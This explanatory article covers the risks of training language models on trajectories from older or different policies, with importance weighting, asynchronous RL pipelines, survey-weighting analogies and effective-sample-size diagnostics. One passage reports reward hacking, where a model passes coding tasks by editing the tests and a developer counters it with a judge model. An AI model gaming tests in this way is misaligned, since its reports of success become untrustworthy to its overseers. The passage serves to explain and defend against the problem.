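# Risks of training on trajectories generated by a different or older policy

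## What does it mean to train on another policy's trajectories?

Off-policy training means updating a model on text that the current model did not write. The text may come from an older copy of the model, the same copy running on different software, or another model. This happens routinely in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It also happens whenever a developer fine-tunes one model on another model's answers.

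A *policy* is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or action. A *trajectory*, or *rollout*, is the complete record of what a policy produced in one attempt at a task, including any tool calls and their results. The *reward* is the trajectory's score, such as 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. The *learner policy* is the current version of the model being trained, and the *behavior policy* is the policy that generated a given trajectory. The data are *on-policy* if these two policies are identical and *off-policy* otherwise.

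### The update, with two possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. A is right and earns 1, B is wrong and earns 0, and the learner gives each a probability of 0.5. Training should make A more likely. The standard method, the *policy gradient*, draws an answer, works out which change in the parameters would make that answer more probable, and makes that change in proportion to the reward. In symbols,

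∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log p(y)]

where p(y) is the learner's probability of trajectory y, R is the reward, and both averages run over trajectories that the learner itself draws.

If the learner's only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Half the draws are A, with reward 1, and half are B, with reward 0, so the average update is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which equals the slope of the expected reward.

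Most systems replace the reward with an *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward on that prompt. With a baseline of 0.5, A counts as +0.5 and B as −0.5, and the average update is still 0.25. On-policy, a constant baseline changes only the variance of the estimate.

All of this assumes that answers appear in the data as often as the learner would produce them. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where this assumption fails. Suppose every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. On-policy, the pushes toward A and B cancel. But if the data comes from an older copy of the model that gave A a probability of only 0.2, the average update is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3, which moves the learner back toward the older copy. They show that, in general, the uncorrected update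 contains a term that pulls the learner toward whichever policy wrote the data, and that this term carries no information about which answers succeeded.

The standard remedy is to multiply each trajectory's contribution by an *importance weight*, the learner's probability of the trajectory divided by the behavior policy's. Here A gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and B gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When every answer earns 1, the weighted pushes are +0.25 and −0.25, so they cancel again. With the original rewards, the weighted average is 0.25, which is correct, while the unweighted average is 0.1.

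The weights restore the average over many draws. In any one batch, though, each A counts as much as four Bs, so the estimate depends heavily on how many As were drawn. If the old copy gave A zero probability, A would never appear, and no weight could correct for its absence. A policy's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, and the behavior policy's support has to cover the learner's.

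For a long text, the weight of the whole trajectory is the product of one ratio per token. Most systems instead apply each ratio separately to its own token, which keeps the weights moderate. However, *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the preceding text, which still comes from the behavior policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) recurs throughout this literature. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in four are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning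 for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the model learns nothing from the computation used on that group. GRPO then multiplies the advantages by per-token importance ratios and limits how far those ratios can move the update.

### Where off-policy data come from

The closest source to the learner's own policy is the same model run on different software. Developers generate text with an inference engine built for speed and compute gradients with a separate training engine. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces how the two engines assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. Part of the reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In Marek and Ryabinin's example, which uses a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3 but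 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2. The gaps in probability are usually tiny, but in the training runs behind *LongCat-Next* (2026), a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in one engine and about 0.01 in the other, while the rest of the sequence differed by around a thousandth.

Sampling settings can also change the behavior policy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes excluding the least likely tokens during generation so that a stray one does not derail a long task. To account for this change, the team records which tokens remained at each step and computes the learner's probabilities over the same set.

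In the next case, the behavior policy is a snapshot of the learner from some updates ago. *Staleness*, or *policy lag*, is the number of updates the learner has made since that snapshot. A *replay buffer*, which stores past trajectories for the learner to draw from, can increase the lag, depending on how long it keeps them. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a staleness limit of one update, while one replay method in Gholipour and colleagues' survey allows ten.

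Changing a model's prompt also changes its policy, even if the weights stay the same. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, an undated blog survey, describes self-distillation methods in which a model supervises itself with extra material in its context, such as a hint or a verified answer. Text that a model writes with a hint in its context is off-policy for the same model without the hint.

An earlier generation of the model is further from the policy being trained. Reflection had an earlier version of its model write the trajectories for Beam's first fine-tuning phase, then filtered them for correctness and quality. A different model is furthest, as in distillation, where a *student* learns from a *teacher's* outputs or probabilities.

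This ordering is by ancestry, and ordering by measured distance can give a different result. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare several of these sources for a 7-billion-parameter student. They measure how far two policies' next-token probabilities diverge, in nats per token, where zero means that the probabilities agree.

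| What wrote the trajectories | Distance from the learner (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Current weights, standard 16-bit engine | 0.0008 |
| Weights up to eight versions old | 0.0028 |
| The untrained student, measured after 100 and 200 updates | 0.082 |
| Current weights, low-precision engine in every layer | 0.56–0.68 |

So on this model, a low-precision copy of the current weights was much further from the current policy than a faithful copy from 200 updates earlier. This result is specific to the model. Nearly all of the low-precision gap came from how one engine stored its first layer's record of the preceding text, and a similar low-precision recipe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a distance of only about 0.01.

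Another reason staleness is a loose guide is that eight small updates may matter less than one large one. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that lag is measured in updates, but how far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and on whether successive updates point the same way.

### How an asynchronous pipeline works

Nobody trains on stale data for its own sake. The reason is idle hardware.

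*Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a training framework, divides RL into three stages: generate trajectories, update the policy on them, and send the new weights back to the machines that generate. If the stages take turns, as in synchronous training, the training machines wait for the slowest trajectory in the batch, and then the generating machines wait for the update. Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's comparison of open-source RL libraries, estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.7 hours to generate a batch of 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each on a single H100 chip. In earlier measurements collected by Gholipour and colleagues, generation took between 70% and more than 90% of the time in a synchronous step. In their own measurements, which used shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%.

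Adding chips shortens the average wait for rollouts but does little to speed up the slowest ones. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took longer than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one contributing rollout had taken more than six hours. A synchronous system would have had to wait for that rollout before continuing. GRPO causes a similar but smaller delay because it can't compute an answer's advantage until every answer in the group has finished.

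The asynchronous solution splits the hardware into two pools and lets each run at its own pace:

1. The generation pool writes trajectories continuously, using the latest weights it has received.
2. Each finished trajectory goes into a buffer, along with its reward, the probability the behavior policy gave each token, and the version of the weights that wrote it.
3. The training pool takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough, makes an update, and starts on the next batch.
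4. The new weights go out to the generation pool, which loads them and carries on.

At the fourth step, some answers are still half written when the new weights arrive. Discarding them would waste the longest answers, which take the most compute. In the setup that *Li²SAO* (2026) studies, the system pauses an unfinished answer, keeps the text so far, and resumes from there with the new weights. Reflection does much the same without the pause. The first third of a trajectory may therefore come from one version and the rest from two or three later ones, so carefully designed systems record which version generated each token.

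*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits the resulting lag into the part that builds up while a trajectory is being generated and the part that builds up while the finished trajectory waits in the buffer. Suppose version 10 generates the first half of a trajectory, version 12 generates the second half, and the trainer uses it at version 15. The tokens in the first half are five versions old and those in the second half are three, for an average of four. Of that average, one version comes from generation and three from waiting. The waiting part grows when generation outpaces training, so it can be large even for short answers.

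In Beam's run, tokens came from a policy that was on average five versions behind the learner. Just after a restart, when the generating and training policies had the same weights, the distance between the two was 0.000087 nats per token. The median over the run was 0.00022, so staleness increased the distance, but it stayed very small in absolute terms.

Asynchronous training saves a lot of time. In *A-3PO*, Li, Wu and Shen (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on maths problems. Synchronous training took 26.15 hours, while asynchronous training took 16.10 hours with an established correction for staleness and 14.54 hours with their own correction, which needs less compute. The asynchronous runs also ended with higher rewards, about 0.62 compared with 0.44, but the stale data may not be the reason, since the synchronous run used a different loss function.

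By 2026 this had become the normal way to run large-scale RL, at least among developers who publish their methods. In March, Hugging Face called asynchronous RL the dominant paradigm for post-training at scale. The sixteen libraries it examined are weak evidence on their own, because it chose libraries built around asynchronous training, and its own widely used library, TRL, was still synchronous at the time. The model reports are better evidence. *GLM-5* (2026), which cites severe idle time on long agent tasks, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe fully asynchronous systems. Reflection also ran Beam's training this way on 10,500 chips, generating more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. These are all open-weight models, and this evidence doesn't show how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their pipelines.

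### Two separate risks

The first risk is statistical. The update may be a poor estimate of the one that on-policy data would have given. Without importance weights, the estimate is biased toward the behavior policy. The weights correct this bias but can make the estimate noisy, because a few trajectories with large weights may determine the whole update. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

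The second risk remains even when the estimate is perfect. Suppose answer A passes its tests by editing them, and the grader gives it a reward of 1. Even with exact weights and a million samples, the learner will learn to edit tests reliably. Reflection had this problem when training Beam, so it used a second model as a judge to cancel the reward for such solutions, and revised the judge's instructions during the run as new tricks appeared.

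Exact importance weights cancel the pull toward the other policy, leaving only what the reward favors. Fine-tuning on another model's text normally uses no such weights, since the aim is imitation, so the model is trained to reproduce everything in the text, including habits that no filter was designed to catch. This kind of training is also very stable. Marek and Ryabinin note that supervised fine-tuning tolerates data from an entirely different model without any correction, though this mismatch is far larger than the ones that wreck RL runs. A smooth training curve therefore gives some reassurance about instability, but none about whether the model is picking up the other model's habits.

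## What do survey statistics say about samples with very unequal weights?

Survey samples come from the wrong distribution because some people are easier to reach than others. Statisticians have long corrected for this by counting some respondents more heavily, much as importance weighting corrects for trajectories generated by a different policy.

### Why surveys weight their respondents

Suppose a region has 7,000 city residents and 20,000 rural residents, and a pollster interviews seven people from the city and one from the countryside. If 40% of city residents and 60% of rural residents favor a policy, true support is 54.8%. But over many repeats of this poll, the share of respondents in favor would average 42.5%, because city residents make up seven eighths of the sample and only about a quarter of the population.

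The usual correction weights each respondent by the inverse of their chance of selection. Each city resident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an interview, so each city respondent counts as 1,000 people. The rural respondent counts as 20,000. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general version in 1952. If y is a person's answer and p is their chance of selection, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the population total is the sum of y/p over everyone in the sample.

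This estimate is unbiased. If the survey were repeated many times, a person with value y and selection probability p would appear in a fraction p of the samples and add y/p each time. Their average contribution would be p × y/p = y, the same as in a full census. The argument fails for people with no chance of selection, just as it fails for trajectories the behavior policy has no chance of generating.

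Importance weighting is the same method as the inverse probability weighting used in surveys, as Datta and Polson (2022) explain in *Inverse Probability Weighting*. An importance weight is the target probability divided by the sampling probability. In a survey, the target population counts everyone equally, so only the denominator varies.

The correction can make the estimate very noisy. In this poll, one rural respondent has 20/27 of the weight, or 74%. If that person favors the policy, the estimate is at least 74%, and if not, it is at most 26%. The estimates average 54.8% over many polls, but no single poll can come within 19 points of that average.

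Datta and Polson also give an upper bound on the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of an average. If n people each respond to a yes-or-no question with a known probability of at least δ, the variance is at most 1/(nδ²). So if the smallest response probability falls tenfold, the bound becomes a hundred times larger.

### Kish's effective sample size

The statistician Leslie Kish quantified this loss in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* using the *effective sample size* (ESS), the number of equally weighted respondents who would give an equally precise estimate.

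The derivation starts from the weighted mean, Σwy / Σw. Dividing by the sum of the weights, and not by a known population size, makes this the *Hájek estimator*, which Datta and Polson describe as slightly biased but usually more stable than Horvitz–Thompson. Treat the weights as fixed numbers, and suppose the answers are independent and all have the same variance σ². Multiplying an answer by w multiplies its variance by w², so

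Var(weighted mean) = σ² Σw² / (Σw)²

With n equal weights this is just σ²/n. The ratio of the two variances is the *design effect*:

design effect = n Σw² / (Σw)² = 1 + CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. The second equality holds because the average squared weight equals the squared mean plus the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives

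ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the poll's weights can be written as seven 1s and a 20. They sum to 27, and their squares sum to 407. The effective sample size (ESS) is therefore 729/407, or about 1.8 out of 8. The design effect is about 4.5, which makes the standard error 2.1 times what it would be with eight equal weights.

The formula assumes that the weights and the outcomes are nearly unrelated. Kish called such weights "haphazard". If the weights and outcomes are related, the formula can be wrong in either direction, because some unequal sampling plans are better than equal ones.

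### Basu's elephants

The best-known warning about unbiased weighting comes from Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Old records show that Sambo was of average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply his weight by 50. The circus statistician objects that this method is not unbiased. They compromise on a random draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

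The draw picks Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is Sambo's weight times 100/99, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The estimator is still unbiased. Suppose every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, so the herd weighs 250 tonnes. The estimate is 5.05 tonnes in 99% of draws and 24,500 tonnes in the other 1%. The mean estimate is exactly 250 tonnes, with a standard deviation of about 2,440 tonnes.

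The mistake here is using probabilities that have almost nothing to do with how much each elephant weighs, not making them unequal. If the owner picked each elephant with probability proportional to its weight, y/p would be the same for all of them, and the estimate of the total would be exactly right whichever elephant was picked. Doing this exactly requires already knowing the weights, but probabilities based on the old records would come close. Kish's formula would count that plan's unequal sampling weights as a loss, even though they make the estimate accurate.

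Hájek's answer to Basu also used the records. His method divides the sampled elephant's current weight by its old weight, then multiplies the result by the herd's old total. If Jumbo is drawn and has gained 5%, the estimate is the old total plus 5%. The selection probability cancels out, so an unlikely draw no longer produces an absurd estimate.

### Trimming the largest weights

When a sample has already been collected and its weights are very unequal, survey statisticians often trim them. They choose a cap and lower every larger weight to it. Sometimes they also raise the smallest weights to a floor.

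*Digital technologies and performance incentives* (2024), a typical case, uses a Swiss employer survey with a low response rate. It multiplies weights that correct for non-response by weights that make groups of firms comparable, which makes extreme weights more extreme. Before trimming, the largest weight was about 22, against a mean of about 2. The researchers cut the weights off at the 5th and 95th percentiles and checked how other cut-offs changed the results. There is no standard cut-off, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which tests simulated survey respondents, uses the 1st and 99th percentiles.

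In the poll, capping the weight of 20 at 5 raises the ESS from 1.8 to 4.5. But it also makes the poll count rural residents as 42% of the population instead of their actual 74%, which lowers the estimate's average from 54.8% to 48.3%.

| Sample | Weights | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people | Full | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| 8 people | Capped at 5 | 23 | 6.5 | 24 |
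| 800 people, same mix | Full | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 800 people, same mix | Capped at 5 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The last column shows the overall error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. With eight people, trimming clearly reduces the error. With 800, it nearly doubles the error, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias from a fixed cap. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) likewise recommends moderate trimming, especially for small samples.

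*Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) proposes choosing the cap on the weights that minimizes an estimate of the total error. It also shows that the bias remaining at that cap is usually too large to ignore when computing a confidence interval. Only lighter trimming avoids this problem. Capping importance weights in model training involves the same trade-off between bias and variance.

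### From surveys to particle filters

Monte Carlo methods, which estimate averages by random simulation, have the same problem. When the distribution of interest (the *target*) is hard to sample from, a statistician can sample from an easier one (the *proposal*) and reweight the samples. Augustine Kong proposed a measure of the loss of precision from unequal weights in a 1992 technical report, and Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to a missing-data problem in 1994.

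*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) re-examines the derivation of the effective sample size (ESS). The exact ESS is the number of draws, N, times the variance of an estimate from N direct draws from the target, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. In most problems neither variance is computable, so Kong approximated the ESS as N/(1 + Var(w)) for weights that average 1, which amounts to Kish's formula.

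Deriving this expression takes two Taylor approximations and drops a remainder term, which Kong, Liu and Wong conceded was not guaranteed to be negligible. The last step, from this expression to the formula people compute from their drawn weights, appears in neither paper. Elvira and colleagues could find it only in a 2010 post on Robert's blog. Kish's simpler derivation doesn't justify the formula for Monte Carlo work, because it treats the weights as fixed. Monte Carlo weights are random, and each one depends on the same draw as the value it multiplies.

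*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to reinforcement learning, computing it over the trajectories in a training batch. This use assumes that a trajectory's gradient is only weakly correlated with its weight. That assumption may not hold, because updates since the behavior policy's snapshot should have made successful answers more likely, so successful trajectories will tend to have larger weights. In the earlier two-answer example, the right answer had a weight of 2.5 and the wrong one 0.625.

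The most extreme weights occurred in *particle filters*, which track something that nobody can observe directly, such as the true number of infections in an epidemic. The program keeps many guesses, called particles. At each step it moves every particle forward using a model, then multiplies the particle's weight by how well that particle fits the newest observation. If one particle fits each observation twice as well as another, its weight is 1,024 times as large after ten observations. *MapReduce Particle Filtering with Exact Resampling and Deterministic Runtime* (2017) notes that the variance of the weights provably grows over time, until a single particle dominates the average. Specialists call this *weight degeneracy*. The weight of a whole trajectory is also a product, so it can degenerate in the same way.

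The standard remedy is *resampling*, which draws a new set of particles from the old set, with probability proportional to weight, and gives them all equal weight. This copies heavy particles several times and drops most of the light ones. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) credits Gordon, Salmond and Smith with combining these steps into a practical filter, published in 1993, and Kitagawa with a closely related one.

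Overly frequent resampling leaves a population of near-duplicate particles, which *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter* (2017) calls sample impoverishment. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) describes the common rule of resampling only when the ESS falls below some fraction of the number of particles, such as half.

Resampling works in a particle filter because each copy moves at random in the next step, so the copies soon separate. It does much less for a fixed sample. Resampling the eight poll respondents would produce about six copies of the rural one on average. All eight weights would then be equal and the ESS would be 8, but the pollster would still have talked to only one rural resident.

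### What the effective sample size leaves out

That last example is one of several defects Elvira and colleagues identify. The formula uses only the weights, so its result is the same whether or not the draws differ from one another.

The effective sample size (ESS) also does not depend on what the statistician wants to estimate. Elvira and colleagues consider a proposal identical to the target, a standard normal distribution, so every weight is 1 and the ESS equals N. Suppose those draws are used to estimate the probability of a value more than four standard deviations from the mean, which is about 6 in 100,000. With 1,000 draws, the estimate will be zero about 94% of the time. Similarly, if a model shows a behavior once in 10,000 attempts, a perfectly on-policy batch of 1,000 trajectories has an ESS of 1,000 but about a 90% chance of containing no example of that behavior.

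A low ESS isn't conclusive either, though many people take it as proof of failure. Elvira and colleagues found a counterexample by estimating the mean of a normal distribution with draws from a proposal that had the same center and a wider spread. For a range of spreads, the weighted estimate was more precise than one from N direct draws, so the exact ESS was above N. The formula can never exceed N, so it wrongly indicated a loss of precision. It also can't fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite and the exact ESS is zero. When they moved the proposal's center away from the target's, the formula always overstated the ESS, by more as the gap grew.

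I think the most serious problem is that the formula uses only the draws that happened to occur.

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example in which a million possible outcomes are sampled uniformly. The target puts just over half its probability on the last outcome and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so the last outcome has a weight of about 500,000 and every other outcome has a weight of 0.5. A sample of 1,000 draws misses the last outcome 99.9% of the time. All the drawn weights are then equal, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1,000, the maximum, even though the sample is missing the outcome that holds more than half of the target's probability.

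They also study a related check, which estimates the variance of the weighted average from the sample and passes when that estimate is small. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the check will very probably have passed, whatever the target and proposal are. Some problems need far more draws than others, so the check can pass before the weighted average is accurate. The theorem's sample sizes are too large to matter in practice (around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but the failure also appears at ordinary sizes. When they used 100 flips of a fair coin to stand in for 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the estimated error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the weighted average was badly wrong. Their proof doesn't cover checks that divide by the sum of the weights, as ESS does, though they suspect that these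 have the same flaw.

### Other diagnostics

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the absolute value of the quantity being averaged before applying the ESS formula. In training, that quantity involves the advantage. Suppose a batch has seven weights of 1 and one of 20, but the trajectory with weight 20 has an advantage of zero and the others have advantages of +1 or −1. The heavy trajectory adds nothing to the update. If we multiply the weights by the absolute advantages alone, the formula gives 7, while the ordinary ESS is still 1.8.

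Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the poll, the largest weight's share is 0.74. They acknowledge that the measure can fail, and they use the example with a million outcomes to show how.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights, about 95 out of 1,000. The curve's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the upper tail is. When k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite theoretical variance and the ordinary ESS becomes highly unreliable. The method replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which causes less bias than lowering them all to one cap.

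In their simulations, the smoothed estimates remained useful up to a k of about 0.7, and the software warns the user when k is higher. Even at 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times for direct sampling.

Fitting the tail of the weights doesn't help in the example with a million outcomes, because all the drawn weights are 0.5. Their average can still hint at a problem. If the proposal covers the target, importance weights average exactly 1 over all possible draws, but these average 0.5. ESS can't show this difference, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves ESS unchanged. In many statistical problems the average can't be checked against 1, because the target's probabilities are known only up to an unknown constant. Language models give exact probabilities for each token, so a developer can check a batch's average weight as well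 as its ESS.

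## How quickly do the weights degenerate as policies drift apart?

In the two-answer example, the weights were 2.5 and 0.625, which would be manageable with a moderately large batch. But a language model's trajectory can be thousands of tokens long, and its weight is the product of one factor per token.

### A product of small differences

Because a model writes one token at a time, a trajectory's weight is

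w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

where r_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for token t, given the same preceding text. Tool results drop out of the ratio, because a tool responds in the same way whichever policy called it.

Suppose the learner's probability for every token in an answer is 1% higher than the behavior policy's, so each ratio is 1.01. The weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. If each ratio is 0.99, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004.

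The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the horizon, which is the number of steps in a trajectory. Liu, Tang and colleagues named this problem the *curse of horizon* in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). Dividing the weights by their sum often helps, but in general the exponential growth remains.

One solution is to weight states instead of whole histories. In one example, an agent walks around a circle, and one policy favors clockwise steps while the other favors counterclockwise. Weights for entire walks vary enormously, but both policies visit each point equally often, so one ratio per step is enough to estimate the average reward.

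This doesn't help with language models. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's state in the usual way, as the prompt plus every token written so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching it is the same product that the method was meant to avoid.

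### From divergence to effective sample size

Write p for the learner policy and q for the behavior policy. Averaged over the behavior policy's trajectories, the weight p/q is exactly 1, because Σ q × p/q = Σ p = 1. The ESS divided by the number of samples n is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. As the sample grows, the numerator approaches 1, so

ESS/n → 1 / E_q[w²] = 1 / (1 + χ²)

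Here χ² is the *chi-square divergence* of the learner from the behavior policy, defined as E_q[(w − 1)²]. Since the weights average 1, this is their variance. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives the same relation. In the two-answer example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625, so the ESS is 1/1.5625 = 64% of the sample.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* gives a simpler bound. In the direction that matters here, it is

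KL(p‖q) = E_p[log w]

which is the average log-weight over the learner's own trajectories, in nats. The average squared weight over the behavior policy's trajectories equals the average weight over the learner's, and an average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm. So 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), and in the large-sample limit

ESS/n ≤ exp(−KL(p‖q))

In the two-answer example, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats and the bound is 80%, compared with the true 64%.

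In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this bound and then assume, as a heuristic, that the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of updates. This is approximately true if successive updates point in unrelated directions. If they all point the same way, the KL divergence, while small, grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, and the ESS falls faster.

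How quickly the weights degenerate depends heavily on the direction of the divergence. Suppose two policies differ only on one token, which has a probability of 0.4 under one and 0.01 under the other, about the gap seen in the LongCat-Next runs. If the learner gives the token the higher probability, the ESS share is 6%, because the behavior policy rarely samples the token and each sample that contains it has a weight of 40. If the probabilities are swapped, the ESS share is 61%. Many samples then contribute almost nothing, but none has a weight above 1.65.

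The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is easier to measure because it averages over text the behavior policy has already written. It doesn't bound the effective sample size the way KL(p‖q) does, although the two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close.

### How many samples are enough?

ESS compares variances. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the weighted average needs roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples to probably be close to the right answer.

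A typical trajectory from the learner has a log-weight near KL(p‖q), so the behavior policy generates it about exp(KL) times less often than the learner does. A batch with far fewer than exp(KL) samples probably contains nothing like the learner's typical output.

The threshold isn't perfectly sharp. If the log-weights of the learner's trajectories vary by about s around their mean, the exponent is uncertain by a small multiple of s. Well below the threshold, even the average weight will probably be less than 1.

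The sample size given by the KL formula can be much lower than one based on variance. In one example, where 100 flips of a fair coin are used to estimate averages for a biased coin, the KL formula gives about 3,700 samples and the variance formula gives about 2.8 million. Most of the variance comes from sequences with around 84 heads, which even the biased coin rarely produces. A low effective sample size (ESS) can therefore overstate how many samples an ordinary average needs.

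Rare behaviors need more samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) discusses Chatterjee and Diaconis's version of the theorem for this case, which replaces the learner's distribution with its distribution over trajectories that show the behavior. If the two policies are identical and the behavior occurs once in 10,000 trajectories, the divergence is log 10,000, and the formula gives 10,000 samples. Any mismatch between the policies on those trajectories adds to the exponent.

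### A worked example

Suppose the per-token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The learner's probability for a typical token is then within about 5% of the behavior policy's. For the weights to average 1, the mean log-ratio must be −0.00125.

Over T tokens, the log-weight is normal with variance 0.0025T. The average squared weight is exp(0.0025T), so the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−0.0025T) of the actual sample size. The KL divergence is half the variance, or 0.00125T.

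| Answer length (tokens) | Median weight | What a batch of 512 is worth (answers) | Learner's probability on trajectories heavier than any in a typical batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.61 | 188 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 42 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | less than a hundred-millionth | 98% |

The average weight is 1 in every row, but as answers get longer, more of that average comes from trajectories that almost never appear. At 4,000 tokens, about 22,000 off-policy answers would be worth one on-policy answer by this measure. Answers this long are normal, and *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) notes that rollouts often exceed 10,000 tokens.

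An ESS computed from the batch would be at least 1, not 0.02, because the square of the sum of positive weights is always at least the sum of their squares. With 512 answers of 4,000 tokens, it would usually be between 2 and 20. But more than half of the learner's probability is on trajectories with larger weights than any in a typical batch. So a computed ESS of 5 could mean that the batch is worth five answers or far less than one.

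If the independence assumption is right, the standard deviation of the log-weight should grow with the square root of the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured this at three points while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that it closely followed that curve. This supports the growth rate, but it doesn't show that the extreme weights follow a normal distribution. A single token with a weight of 40, as in the example above, reduces the ESS share about as much as 1,100 ordinary tokens here.

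The assumed drift of 0.00125 nats per token is also realistic. It falls between the median of 0.00022 in Beam's run and the 0.0028 that Yu and colleagues measured for weights up to eight versions old. If those figures approximate the KL divergence in the relevant direction, the ESS share at 1,000 tokens would be at most 6% for Yu and colleagues' data and at most 80% for Beam's. At 32,000 tokens, Beam's would be below 0.1%.

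### Whole-trajectory weights and per-token weights

Most systems avoid this by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. In the worked example, the ESS share over tokens is then 99.75%, whatever the length of the answer. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) compute ESS this way in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* and note that response length alone does not lower it. They also acknowledge that the resulting gradient is biased.

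*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias is small when every token's ratio is close to 1. If each ratio is written as 1 + δ, their product is 1, plus the sum of the δs, plus products of two or more δs. When every δ is tiny, those products are negligible, and dropping them leaves the objective with per-token weights, which is therefore a first-order approximation to the correct objective.

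The approximation gets less accurate as trajectories get longer. If every δ is 0.01, then after 10 tokens the first-order value is 1.10 and the true product is 1.105. After 1,000 tokens, the first-order value is 11 and the true product is 21,000. When the δs have random signs, as in the worked example, the errors partly cancel, but the sum of the δs still has a standard deviation of 0.05√T, which reaches 1 at 400 tokens. At that length, the ESS share of the whole-trajectory weights has fallen to 37%. Drift that makes the exact weights noisy also makes the per-token approximation inaccurate, so a high per-token ESS on long answers is not evidence that the correction is adequate.

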